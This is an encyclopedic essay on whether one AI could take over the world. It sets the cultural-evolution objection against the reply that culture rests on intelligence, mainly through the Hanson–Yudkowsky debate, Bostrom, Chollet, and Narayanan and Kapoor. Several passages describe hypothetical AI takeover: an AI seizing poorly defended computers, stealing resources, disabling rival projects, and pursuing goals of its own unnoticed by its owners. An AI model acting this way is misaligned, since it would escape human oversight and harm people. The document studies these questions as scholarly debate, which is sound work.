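# The cultural-evolution objection to takeover by a single AI, and the reply that culture rests on intelligence

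## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

The cultural-evolution objection is an argument against the idea that one artificial intelligence (AI) could take over the world. Both the objection and the idea it opposes start from the relation between humans and the other great apes. Humans dominate chimpanzees, deciding how much forest they keep and whether hunters may shoot them. If a difference in intelligence explains this, then a machine as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees would presumably dominate humans in the same way.

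The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), using gorillas instead of chimpanzees. He wrote that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, the fate of humanity would depend on the machines.

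Objectors accept that humans dominate chimpanzees but dispute that individual intelligence explains it. They argue that a lone human has little power, and that humans outclass chimpanzees because of a stock of knowledge, tools and institutions that was built over many generations and is now spread across billions of people. On this view, an AI smarter than any one person would still have to compete with that whole stock. Defenders of the chimpanzee comparison reply that chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build such a stock and have not done so, and that the explanation therefore still comes back to intelligence.

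Apart from the dispute between the two camps, the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is also weak because it is a sample of one, as a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong pointed out in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but leopards still kill them. The contributor knew of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in a region controls it. This suggests that humans crossed some qualitative divide, and it leaves open whether a second divide lies between humans and machines.

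### The takeover claim

People infer from the comparison that one system could quickly gain enough power to overrule everybody else. The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks this unlikely, described it in his book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In his scenario, a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in the software architecture of its AI, and the team and AI together quickly find several related ones. Soon the system is better than the entire rest of the world, other AIs included, at some combination of stealing resources and making itself smarter. Within days to months, it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy.

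Writers on the subject call this a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one project quickly goes from a tiny share of the world's capability to more than the rest of the world combined. Hanson allows that smarter machines may greatly speed up economic growth in general, but he doubts that the takeoff would be local, with the gain concentrated in one place.

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes hours, days or weeks, and slow if it takes years or decades. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had begun. In a slow one, several projects would probably advance together. Bostrom gives an example of a speed in between. A project needs a year to bring its AI from human level to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches the crossover, the point after which the AI itself does most of the work of improving it. A rival is six months behind.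 When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of its own crossover, and the leader can use that time to disable it. The example assumes that the rival gains nothing from the leader's progress along the way, and Hanson's argument that one project cannot out-innovate the world is largely an attack on assumptions like this.

Bostrom calls the winner's position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. How large the lead must be depends on the period. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner rule the world of the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

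It is harder to say how large the lead must be. Katja Grace (2014) discussed the concept in *Superintelligence 7*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Participants worked from an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano remarked that even this increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. Another participant thought the requirement far too strong, since a team that could overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal faster than the world economy grows, would not need to out-produce anyone. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether the team gains power through production or force, and Christiano expected AI to be better suited to production.

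The same discussion covered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with superior technology defeated millions. Some participants objected that epidemics and local allies contributed much to the Spanish victories, and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too. The example supports the cultural objection. Nobody in the exchange suggested that the Spaniards had better brains. They had immunity to their own diseases, and ships and steel that their society had learned to make.

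A single AI means one system, together with any copies of it that pursue the same goal. Programs with different owners or different aims count as separate AIs, however similar their code. This distinction matters because divided aims hold large organisations back. Bostrom observes that a company's employees have their own preferences and that rivals can poach or bribe them, whereas the parts of an AI need not have goals that differ from those of the whole.

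A single AI is different from a "singleton", a common term in this literature. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world republic would qualify, and it could contain any number of independent people with conflicting goals. A single AI that took over the world would create a singleton, but most conceivable ways to get one involve no such takeover.

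### Culture, social learning and intelligence

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and improves, until no individual could have invented the whole alone. For example, nobody could make a pencil from scratch, because it depends on people who mine the graphite, fell and saw the wood, and make the glue, paint and metal band, all using tools from still other trades.

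In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), the philosopher Neil Levy gives a non-industrial example, the clothing people need in an Arctic winter. Hunters must first get the caribou, and then somebody has to stretch, scrape and moisten the skins and stretch them again. The parka has to hold heat and let moisture escape. Footwear consists of three layers of stockings, each of a different design, under two kinds of boots. Levy argues that no one person could invent things like these, which took many generations to develop, and that one person may not be able to learn all the skills involved.

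Social learning is learning from other individuals or from what they have made, rather than by one's own trial and error. Examples include watching a neighbour, taking lessons and reading a manual. Social learning is much more common than cumulative culture. Chimpanzees, for example, learn techniques from one another, but little seems to build up from one generation to the next. Since reading counts, a language model (a program that learns from enormous quantities of text) is also a social learner in this sense, and it takes in far more writing than any person could.

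General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, as opposed to skill in one. Bees are a standard example of the latter, since they build excellent hives but cannot build dams. Levy adds subtler cases, such as the mechanisms animals use to turn light into a picture of their surroundings or to notice predators. Evolution can build specialised solutions to such problems because they recur in the same form for countless generations. But a conversation may pass from carrots to computers without warning, so following it requires the ability to connect any subject with any other.

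Even with these definitions, the word "intelligence" is ambiguous, and some of the disagreement comes from that. Levy uses "human intelligence" to mean the problem-solving power that people have by virtue of their brains, and judges it not much more impressive than a gorilla's or a baboon's. In ordinary speech, an intelligent adult has also been to school and does sums in a notation she would never have thought of herself. One reader of the LessWrong essay complained that debates about "human-level" AI confuse three standards: a modern educated human, humanity as a whole, and a *Homo sapiens* picked at random from history. A machine that meets the first standard has already absorbed a good deal of culture, while one that only meets the third may have absorbed none.

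### The long interval

Both sides accept that humans have considerably larger brains than chimpanzees, both absolutely and relative to body size, but that the two brains have much the same plan. Bostrom describes the changes in brain size and organisation as relatively minor, and Hanson, on the other side, also thinks that human and primate brains differ only modestly. Both sides also accept the usual rough dates of about 200,000 years ago or earlier for the origin of *Homo sapiens*, about 12,000 years ago for the beginnings of farming and about 5,000 years ago for writing. People with roughly modern brains therefore lived without farming, towns or writing for more than nine-tenths of the species' history.

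Long before farming, people had spread over most of the globe, which chimpanzees never did, and they depended on food that they had learned from their elders to cook or grind. The writer David Chapman, quoted by another reader of the essay, therefore goes too far in concluding that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. But change was extremely slow compared with what came later. Bostrom estimates that in early prehistory it took on the order of a million years for human productive capacity to grow enough to feed one million more people at subsistence level. The same increase took two centuries by 5000 BC and takes ninety minutes today. Part of the acceleration comes from the larger base, since a big economy adds more in a day than a small one at the same growth rate, but the growth rate itself also rose, first with farming and again with industry.

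This interval makes the question difficult because the two natural comparisons give opposite answers. Humans and chimpanzees today share the planet and most of their ancestry, but their brains differ and only humans have cities, which suggests that the brain made the difference. Comparing humans across time suggests that culture did, since a hunter 50,000 years ago had much the same brain as an engineer today but no electricity. An adequate account must explain both why the human mind was needed and why it achieved so little by itself for so long.

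Both sides cite the fact that the human brain has stayed much the same over time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book warning about superhuman AI. Its online supplement *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* treats this fact as evidence that human intelligence is general, since more or less the same genes that let humans chip handaxes also produced brains that invented agriculture and nuclear reactors. Chapman argues instead that if the brain did not change, innate intelligence cannot be what led to the reactors.

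### The two arguments in outline

The objection has several versions. Most of them come to this:

1. Humans dominate the planet by means of cumulative culture, which no individual could have produced.
2. Without that inheritance, a human brain gives its owner little more power than an ape has.
3. To be more intelligent than any individual human is therefore not yet to rival humanity. The competitor that matters is human society as a whole, with its accumulated knowledge, its machines and its other AIs.
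4. One system that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources cannot overtake that competitor in a short time.

Many people find the first two premises convincing because of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's cases of stranded explorers, well-equipped Europeans who starved or poisoned themselves in places where the local people lived without trouble. Levy concedes that the step to the third is less secure, because competitors can succeed with different abilities. Humans outcompete birds without being able to fly, and machines might outcompete humans without having what made humans successful. Levy still expects an AI with no culture to be far less formidable than people fear. He thinks an AI could acquire culture, but it would then have reason to keep humans around for the diversity of their thinking.

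The reply runs as follows:

1. Humans build up culture and chimpanzees hardly do, so the cause must lie in how human minds work. Whatever in a mind enables it to acquire, keep, improve and pass on cumulative culture is its capacity for culture.
2. In humans this capacity rests on general intelligence, and a modest change in the brain was enough to produce it.
3. A mind with much more general intelligence would have the capacity in greater measure. It would learn what humans know and then add to it faster than they can.
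4. One such system, together with its copies, could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom and Levy agree on more than the two lists suggest. Bostrom does not deny that humans owe their power to culture. He writes that greater intelligence "lets us transmit culture more efficiently", with the result that knowledge and technology accumulate. Levy calls intelligence necessary, though not sufficient. They disagree about how much the brain contributes to this process, and so how much a better brain would add.

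The dispute is partly about whether the capacity for culture is general intelligence or something narrower, such as a readiness to copy others faithfully or a gift for language or cooperation. If it is narrower, a machine could be excellent at solving problems but poor at building on what others know, or good at building on it for reasons unrelated to problem-solving. The answer depends partly on whether bigger brains or richer culture came first in human evolution.

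Another question is whether more of the capacity keeps bringing more power. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) discusses this through a dialogue between two observers who have watched life evolve but have never seen an intelligence. The sceptic asks why chimpanzees should not share in the coming economy of ideas, since they have 95% of their genome in common with the hominids and so ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will cost more than the chimpanzee can offer in return, and that small differences in brains might have discontinuous effects. Asked why, the believer can only list possible reasons, including learning that compounds during childhood and a critical threshold in the nature of thought. Yudkowsky admitted in the discussion below the dialogue that the analogy proves nothing; he meant it to loosen the habit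 of dismissing whatever sounds absurd. Hanson also thinks a threshold is plausible, but concludes that humans could have beaten the other primates through shared culture without much difference in brains. Comparing humans with chimpanzees or gorillas therefore can't settle whether the gain from culture can be had only once.

The two camps also disagree about what a single AI would have to do alone. The objector can argue that if culture needs a population, one mind is not enough, however capable it is. The defender can reply that copies of an AI form a population, and that the AI would also start with the written record of human culture.

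The last question is whether everyone else would keep up, which Hanson raised with Yudkowsky under the dialogue. He argued that the changes that made the human brain could not pass to chimpanzees, because species do not exchange genes, so the first lineage to have them kept the whole benefit. Among humans, imitation and communication spread every innovation to others, which has limited how far its originators could pull ahead. Hanson asked what barrier would stop the same thing from happening with AI. Yudkowsky answered that the innovations would be improvements to the machinery of thought itself. Even if the AIs traded them with one another, a human could not buy a better cortical algorithm and install it.

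## Hanson's argument that one project cannot out-innovate the world

Hanson's question about barriers was part of a longer argument with Yudkowsky. In late 2008 they debated on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a researcher.

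Hanson opened with the business plan of an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools often help to make other tools, and occasionally a few of them improve one another in quick succession. UberTool has found such a set and plans to improve it over many rounds, keeping the main results to itself, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

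Of the people Hanson knew, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to running an UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. The tools had not made its members radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much, because a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

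### Why Hanson expects many small gains

Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Hanson used this definition to attack its premise that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. He argues that a brain contains a great many modules that evolution has refined, each for some kinds of work, and that most tasks use many modules together.

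People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single general faculty could explain this, but Hanson argues that many separate modules would produce the same pattern. Suppose that two tests each draw equally on twenty modules, ten of which they share, and that the quality of each module varies independently from person to person. Scores on the two tests will then correlate at 0.5, even though nobody has a general faculty. The correlation is therefore compatible with Hanson's view that the mind consists of many modules, but it does not favour that view over a single general faculty.

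Hanson thinks human brains differ only slightly from those of other primates, and that the difference lies in their modules and was large enough to let people pass innovations on through culture. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he named the abilities he had in mind. A learner has to watch what somebody else is doing, map it onto their own body, and have the fine motor control to copy it. Better control of the mouth and its sounds helped with language. Hanson regards all these as modest improvements on what chimpanzees can do.

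Computers also do mental tasks by combining modules, and programmers have spent more than seventy years building libraries of them. Software is fragile, so much of the work is writing modules that resemble old ones but function in a slightly different setting. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets customers build on the improvement. A system that could innovate well across most fields would need better versions of thousands of modules. Hanson thinks this is far more than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons and rockets could produce.

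He illustrated this with a blacksmith. Somebody in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, and that it was powerful and involved iron and coal, might have pictured a smith forging an industry by himself and using it to make everybody bow down to him. In fact industry is spread across thousands of places, takes thousands of people to run and needed thousands of inventions. Hanson expects superintelligence to be like that.

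The comparison illustrates his view but doesn't support it, since whether intelligence resembles industry in this respect is the point in dispute. His evidence comes from innovation in other areas. He told the interviewers that the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and that the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He also points out that in every field the most cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. Citations are an indirect measure, however, because they reflect how much attention an idea received, not how much better it made anything work.

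### How fast the project would have to grow

Simple arithmetic shows how much faster than the world a project would have to improve. Suppose that the project starts with a share *s* of the world's capacity, and that its capacity grows at a continuous rate *p* a year while the world's grows at *w*. After *t* years the project has *s*·e^(*pt*) and the world has e^(*wt*). The two are equal when

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / (*p* − *w*).

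If the project starts with a thousandth of the world's capacity, ln(1/*s*) is about 6.9. The world economy doubles roughly every fifteen years, so its growth rate *w* is about 0.046. To reach parity within one year, the project needs a growth rate *p* of about 6.95, which would multiply its capacity by about 1,050 over the year, doubling it about every five weeks. Hanson argues against an even faster scenario, a takeover within weeks. Parity in four weeks would require doubling about every three days. A project that grew twice as fast as the world would need about 150 years to reach parity.

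The time a project needs to match the world's capacity depends only logarithmically on its starting share. At the same growth rates, a project that begins with a millionth of the world's capacity needs only twice as long as one that begins with a thousandth. The gap between the project's growth rate and the world's matters far more. If AI made the world's capacity double every month, a project that started at a thousandth would have to grow about four-million-fold to reach parity within a year.

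When a project's improvements leak, the rest of the world grows faster and the project takes longer to catch up. For example, a project that doubles its capacity every month might reach parity with the rest of the world in ten months if the world keeps growing at its present pace. If enough improvements leak to make the world grow half as fast as the project, parity takes twenty months. If the world grows nine-tenths as fast, parity takes more than eight years.

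The formula treats both growth rates as constant, whereas those who expect a local takeoff think *p* would rise as the AI became better at improving itself. It also covers only general capacity, so it leaves out force and theft. Within these limits, Hanson's case rests on the claim that nothing could keep *p* so far above *w* for long enough. He gives three reasons: improvements spread, the feedback that speeds up one project also speeds up the others, and no single design change helps very much.

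### Whether improvements would spread

Early in the 2008 debate, Hanson used firms that make lawnmowers or mobile phones to illustrate what decides how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win brings resources that help to win again. It tends to be small if competitors can see what the others are doing, follow the same standards or buy parts from one another. The start of life on Earth was a very unequal race, since one form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other. Farming and industry produced much less inequality between first movers and followers, mainly, Hanson argues, because information leaked more easily.

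A project that hides its improvements to stop the leaks also forgoes the revenue that would have helped it grow, but selling them would strengthen its rivals.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several of his own. Competitors with the same values share more, so Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with conflicting aims would be to share anything. Another factor is that some resources cannot serve two users at once. Any number of people can use an unpatented design, but an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs.

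His main answer, given under the dialogue, was that a human cannot install an AI's improved algorithm. He found it strange that Hanson applied the ordinary economics of productivity to changes to the mind itself, as though Engelbart's mouse were comparable to a larger prefrontal cortex.

Hanson replied that this left open why the improvements would not soon reach other AIs, and why an AI would fight over them when it could trade. This is a good reply. Yudkowsky's point explains how machines in general could leave biological humans behind, which would itself be alarming, but a rival AI could presumably run the better algorithm if its owners obtained it. For one AI to leave the others behind, its project would have to keep the algorithm secret or finish before anyone could copy it. Yudkowsky thought competing AIs were unlikely to form a trading economy, so the question hardly arose for him.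 Measurements of how quickly AI firms catch up with one another bear directly on whether one project could stay ahead.

### Whether feedback favours the project

Hanson found the same assumption implicit in one of Bostrom's diagrams, which shows the ability of a project's AI rising past two flat lines. The first line marks the ability of one adult with the usual information sources and technical aids, and the second marks the combined ability of humanity. The usual technical aids include all the software on sale, so the lines can stay flat only if the project shares nothing and everybody else makes little progress in the meantime.

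Hanson accepts that better software makes it easier to write more software and speeds up gains in hardware. But he denies that this helps one project much relative to the others if they benefit nearly as strongly. In the formula, feedback that raises *p* and *w* by the same amount does not change the date of parity.

Yudkowsky's answer relied on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He believed that recursivity and the accumulated advantage of earlier gains explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools could improve, but the people who designed them kept the same brains. An AI that rewrote its own design would also change the intelligence doing the designing.

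Hanson was not convinced that an AI would have more cumulative advantage than a human team with good tools. Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument here, at least for an AI that is already good at AI research, because the loop from its output back to its own abilities would be shorter than any Engelbart had. But every competing project with a similar AI would have a short loop too. The leader gains an advantage over them only if its improvements compound faster than they spread, or if its AI reaches the point where self-improvement becomes useful well before the others do.

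### Whether one change of design could be worth a great deal

The two men debated the subject again in June 2011 at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. Hanson (2011) reported in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the audience favoured Yudkowsky 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson 33 to 32 after it. Hanson made little of his win because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

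Hanson said the key issue is how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Suppose there are many powerful insights, and a brain or program has to be restructured to use them. Hanson granted that a team that found the first could then build an AI that searched for the next more efficiently than all other teams combined, and so on, until it could learn more in a few weeks than the rest of the world knew. He left out the general advantages of computers over brains, such as code that can modify itself, because every AI team has those.

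Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that such insights exist. Two were that human mental abilities share a common factor and that people reason badly in many specific ways. Hanson said that the common factor might reflect clever people marrying one another or some overall resource in brain chemistry. He replied to the second point that any mind has to give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that cheaper computing will improve accuracy without any new architecture.

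Two more objections concerned chimpanzees, since humans dominate them completely and they cannot work as scientists in human society. Hanson again appealed to culture, which in his view brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Language made human culture more precise and portable, and free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Chimpanzees could then neither copy humans nor make themselves useful to them, whereas latecomers to farming and industry still gained a great deal. He attributed chimpanzees' failure to do even simple jobs to temperament, since most animals refuse to take orders that they are clever enough to understand.

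Yudkowsky's remaining reasons were that the invention of science allowed progress in many fields at once, and that researchers working on general AI concentrate on architecture. Hanson thought science had required enough people in communication with each other, and no change to the brain. He pointed out that most AI researchers collect small insights, and that the choice of a few to work on general architectures proves nothing.

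Hanson added other reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare. Whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but only made the population grow faster. The same was true of farming and industry, and he concluded that all three changes had worked by spreading innovations further and faster. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He also cited Eurisko, the AI system whose design Yudkowsky most respected. Its author, Doug Lenat, had concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. But Hanson admitted that Lenat's next system, Cyc, contained a great deal of knowledge and still did not learn fast. He suggested that Cyc might need more knowledge, or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format.

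Later progress in AI supports part of this argument. Language models owe their abilities largely to huge quantities of text and computing power, as Hanson's emphasis on content and hardware would suggest. They fit less well with his picture of thousands of separately built modules, because one general learning procedure, applied to one large body of text, produced skill in translation, programming and much else. Such a procedure might be a single place to improve intelligence, which Hanson said did not exist. Yudkowsky has claimed that events since their debate have favored his views over Hanson's, but they have not yet shown him to be right that one project would pull away.

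Hanson finds a sudden gain plausible for one kind of AI, a brain emulation, which would be a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to do what that brain does. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so most of its value might come with the last few corrections.

### Hanson's position since the debates

In his most cautious forecast, from the 2019 interview, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several, and that the boom then under way looked like earlier ones. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, looked out of line with steady progress, but he recalled an analysis that put it on trend after accounting for the computing power used. His forecast predates ChatGPT and the rapid advances that followed, and it has held up much worse than his argument about single projects. That argument does not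 depend on the forecast, because a local takeoff could be impossible even if human-level AI came early.

Hanson (2022) argued in *Foom update* that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a machine or institution before working out how to control it, and that nobody in the year 1000 could have thought usefully about controlling cars or international courts. A month later, in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), he remarked that the conversation about AI risk had grown much larger and that others in it had not engaged with him for years.

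Hanson (2023) restated his case in *AI risk, again*, after ChatGPT alarmed many people. He expected that some time in the next few centuries the world economy would go through a transition, most likely caused by AI, that would last about a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. For that change to come as a local takeoff, a single venture would have to find one extremely potent innovation and keep others from using it throughout the explosion. The resulting AI would also have to manage its enormous internal coordination problems and pursue goals of its own without its owners noticing in time. Hanson thought it quite rare for an innovation to come in a large lump, to improve abilities broadly, or to stay secret within one project for long, and rarer still for one to do all three.

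Hanson conceded in the same post that the arrival of humans, farming and industry probably each came from a single underlying innovation, but he insisted that in each case large parts of the relevant world had grown together. One critic thought this plainly wrong, because modern humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in part of East Africa, and the other hominids are gone, apart from some shared genes. The example does show how few the first movers were, but the replacement took many thousands of years, and the other hominids had no way to copy a brain. Both sides would still have to say whether rivals could copy advances in AI, as people could copy a plough, or could not, as with a gene.

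*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the 2023 post, attacked his use of trends. It argued that to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would exterminate humanity, one would study the physics of the bomb and ignore the history of economic growth. The reply also dismissed the barriers Hanson had listed, saying that a superintelligent AI could create its own economy from scratch and that its powers would far outweigh any difficulty in coordinating itself. A commenter who appears to be Hanson answered that an AI becomes so dominant only after a local takeoff, so its superintelligence can't explain how its early growth escaped control. That objection is sound, because the dispute is about how a project gets far ahead. The critic then fell back on the belief that simple designs exist for programs that can plan their way to almost any outcome, so the path to the first one need not be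 long, which returned the dispute to the 2011 question of how much a single insight can achieve.

Another participant, who took the danger seriously, worried that employees of a cautious firm might move to a less cautious one and take their knowledge of a new architecture with them. On Hanson's argument, such a leak would be reassuring because it would stop the first firm from keeping its lead. But it would also spread a dangerous technology, and an argument against takeover by one AI doesn't show that many AIs would be safe. In April of that year, Hanson nevertheless argued in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that some concerns about AI were valid but a moratorium would be misguided.

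In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that what would change his mind, above all, is examples of large, lumpy innovations that made a big difference to how well a system performed. To look for them, he proposed having people build systems with different architectures, vary the effort that goes into each, and measure how much of the difference in performance comes from the architecture. An architecture that improves performance by 10% would be useful but would change little about when AI arrives or who controls it, whereas one that improves it by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead of everyone else.

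Hanson would also revise his view if researchers found an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates, perhaps one that lets people do more with abstractions. From what he had read, the brains look much the same in fine detail and differ mainly in the relative emphasis on different parts. But he also observed that a computer program may spend most of its time on 100 lines out of 100,000. The brain's equivalent of the other lines would take up little space but could still be essential. By his own reasoning, this similarity is weak evidence that nothing important changed.

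## The argument that human power lies in tools and institutions

Hanson's case rests on how innovations arise and spread. Other objectors argue that most of what makes people powerful lies outside their heads, in books, machines and organisations. If so, a better brain would add much less than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests. François Chollet, the software engineer who created the neural-network toolkit Keras, applied this argument to intelligence in 2017. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied it to power in 2025 and made predictions that later results can test.

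### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's answers

Chollet's essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* attacks an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, surroundings, upbringing and culture, and that nobody can raise it without limit by improving the brain alone. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

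Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In his view, an octopus's intelligence is specialized for being an octopus, and a human's for being human. Yudkowsky answered that the theorem's average includes worlds without patterns, where nothing could learn anything. To show how one method can be more general than another, he compared ways of predicting a biased coin. Laplace's rule estimates the bias from past tosses. A rule that always gives heads 73% does better if the coin has exactly that bias, but Laplace's rule nearly catches up within a couple of hundred tosses and copes with every other bias too. A person is more general still, because she would notice a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails, whereas Laplace's rule would settle on one-third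 for heads and never improve. Yudkowsky is right that the theorem doesn't stop one mind from being more general than another in the real world, though this leaves open how much power the extra generality brings.

Chollet also doubted that a newly made human brain would survive more than a few days in the body of an octopus, since it has built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. Yudkowsky thought this might be true of the part of the brain that controls movement, but that people with a console and some time would learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. He asked why it should matter that an AI might need three days to master such a body, since needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot.

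Their exchange about children who grow up without human company was also about how much experience a learner needs. Chollet said such children effectively become animals. Yudkowsky replied that evolution lets brains rely on whatever childhood reliably supplies, so these cases don't show how much information the surroundings contribute. He then used the board game Go as an example. Human knowledge of Go is in game records and in the heads of masters, and even the most talented person who had to invent the whole art alone would lose to a low-ranking professional. The program AlphaGo Zero started without any of that knowledge and became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days.

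Go is Yudkowsky's best example, because a single system surpassed a large body of cumulative culture without learning from it. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can simulate it perfectly and play millions of games in a few days. Medicine and politics have no such simulator, so a learner has to wait for patients to recover and voters to vote. Yudkowsky saw no sharp divide between the two kinds of problem, and pointed out that humanity had also taught itself, by a sort of self-play. But that took humanity a very long time, much of it spent trying things out in the world, and the Go example can't show how far an AI could shorten that part.

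Chollet next argued that if the brain determined how well somebody solves problems, people with very high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and would take over the world. Because they don't, he concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a clever contemporary. Yudkowsky replied that the mathematician John von Neumann did not have a brain 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. Human brains differ only slightly from one another, so we can infer little from the cleverest humans about what a very different kind of mind could do. By Chollet's reasoning, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would show that no human could walk on the Moon.

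Chollet, however, argued that humans can build rockets mainly because of civilisation. In his view, billions of brains, along with books, mathematics and the internet, form one system in which individual brains are modules. Civilisation may one day produce an AI smarter than any one person, but no individual could, and he concluded that the AI could not design an AI greater than itself either. Yudkowsky replied that this conclusion needs a further premise, that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has got by working hard on it. He said the chess computer Deep Blue had already shown that premise to be false. He also cited the game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together on an online forum with the help of four chess masters, and inferred that people don't combine their thinking efficiently.

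The Kasparov game is weak evidence against Chollet. It shows that a crowd of players at one moment may have little advantage over a single expert, but Kasparov had spent his life studying what generations of players had worked out. He benefited from cumulative culture as much as his opponents did.

They also disagreed about whether brains limit progress. Chollet wrote that brains had never been much of a bottleneck in designing AI, and that science, which improves its own tools, has advanced steadily without accelerating. He thought physics, for instance, progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can experiment only on computers. He guessed progress might speed up by only a factor of 50, which would still be enormous. He also pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially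 despite its bottlenecks. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but he blamed human bureaucracies, which he thought would not hamper a single unified agent. He allowed that physics might be running out of discoveries, which would slow a machine down too.

### Capability and power

The second version of the argument can hold even if machines could outdo humans at most mental tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because developing new methods, building useful applications and achieving wide adoption each take time. They think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent.

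Their reason is that the word "intelligence" confuses capability, or how well a system performs tasks, with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They hold that power is what matters for judging AI's effects. Jebari and Lundborg (2018) had already made a similar distinction in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, a critique of Bostrom, between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artefacts.

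Narayanan and Kapoor apply the distinction to the long period in which human power grew while the brain stayed much the same. In their sense, modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, and they became so by acquiring knowledge and tools. They regard AI as one more such tool, and therefore see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who have its help. What makes human intelligence special, they write, is "our ability to use tools and to subsume other intelligences into our own".

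That history can't show what a change in the brain would do, because the brain stayed the same. Chollet's argument from people with high IQs has the same weakness, since differences in power have to come from something else when brains hardly vary.

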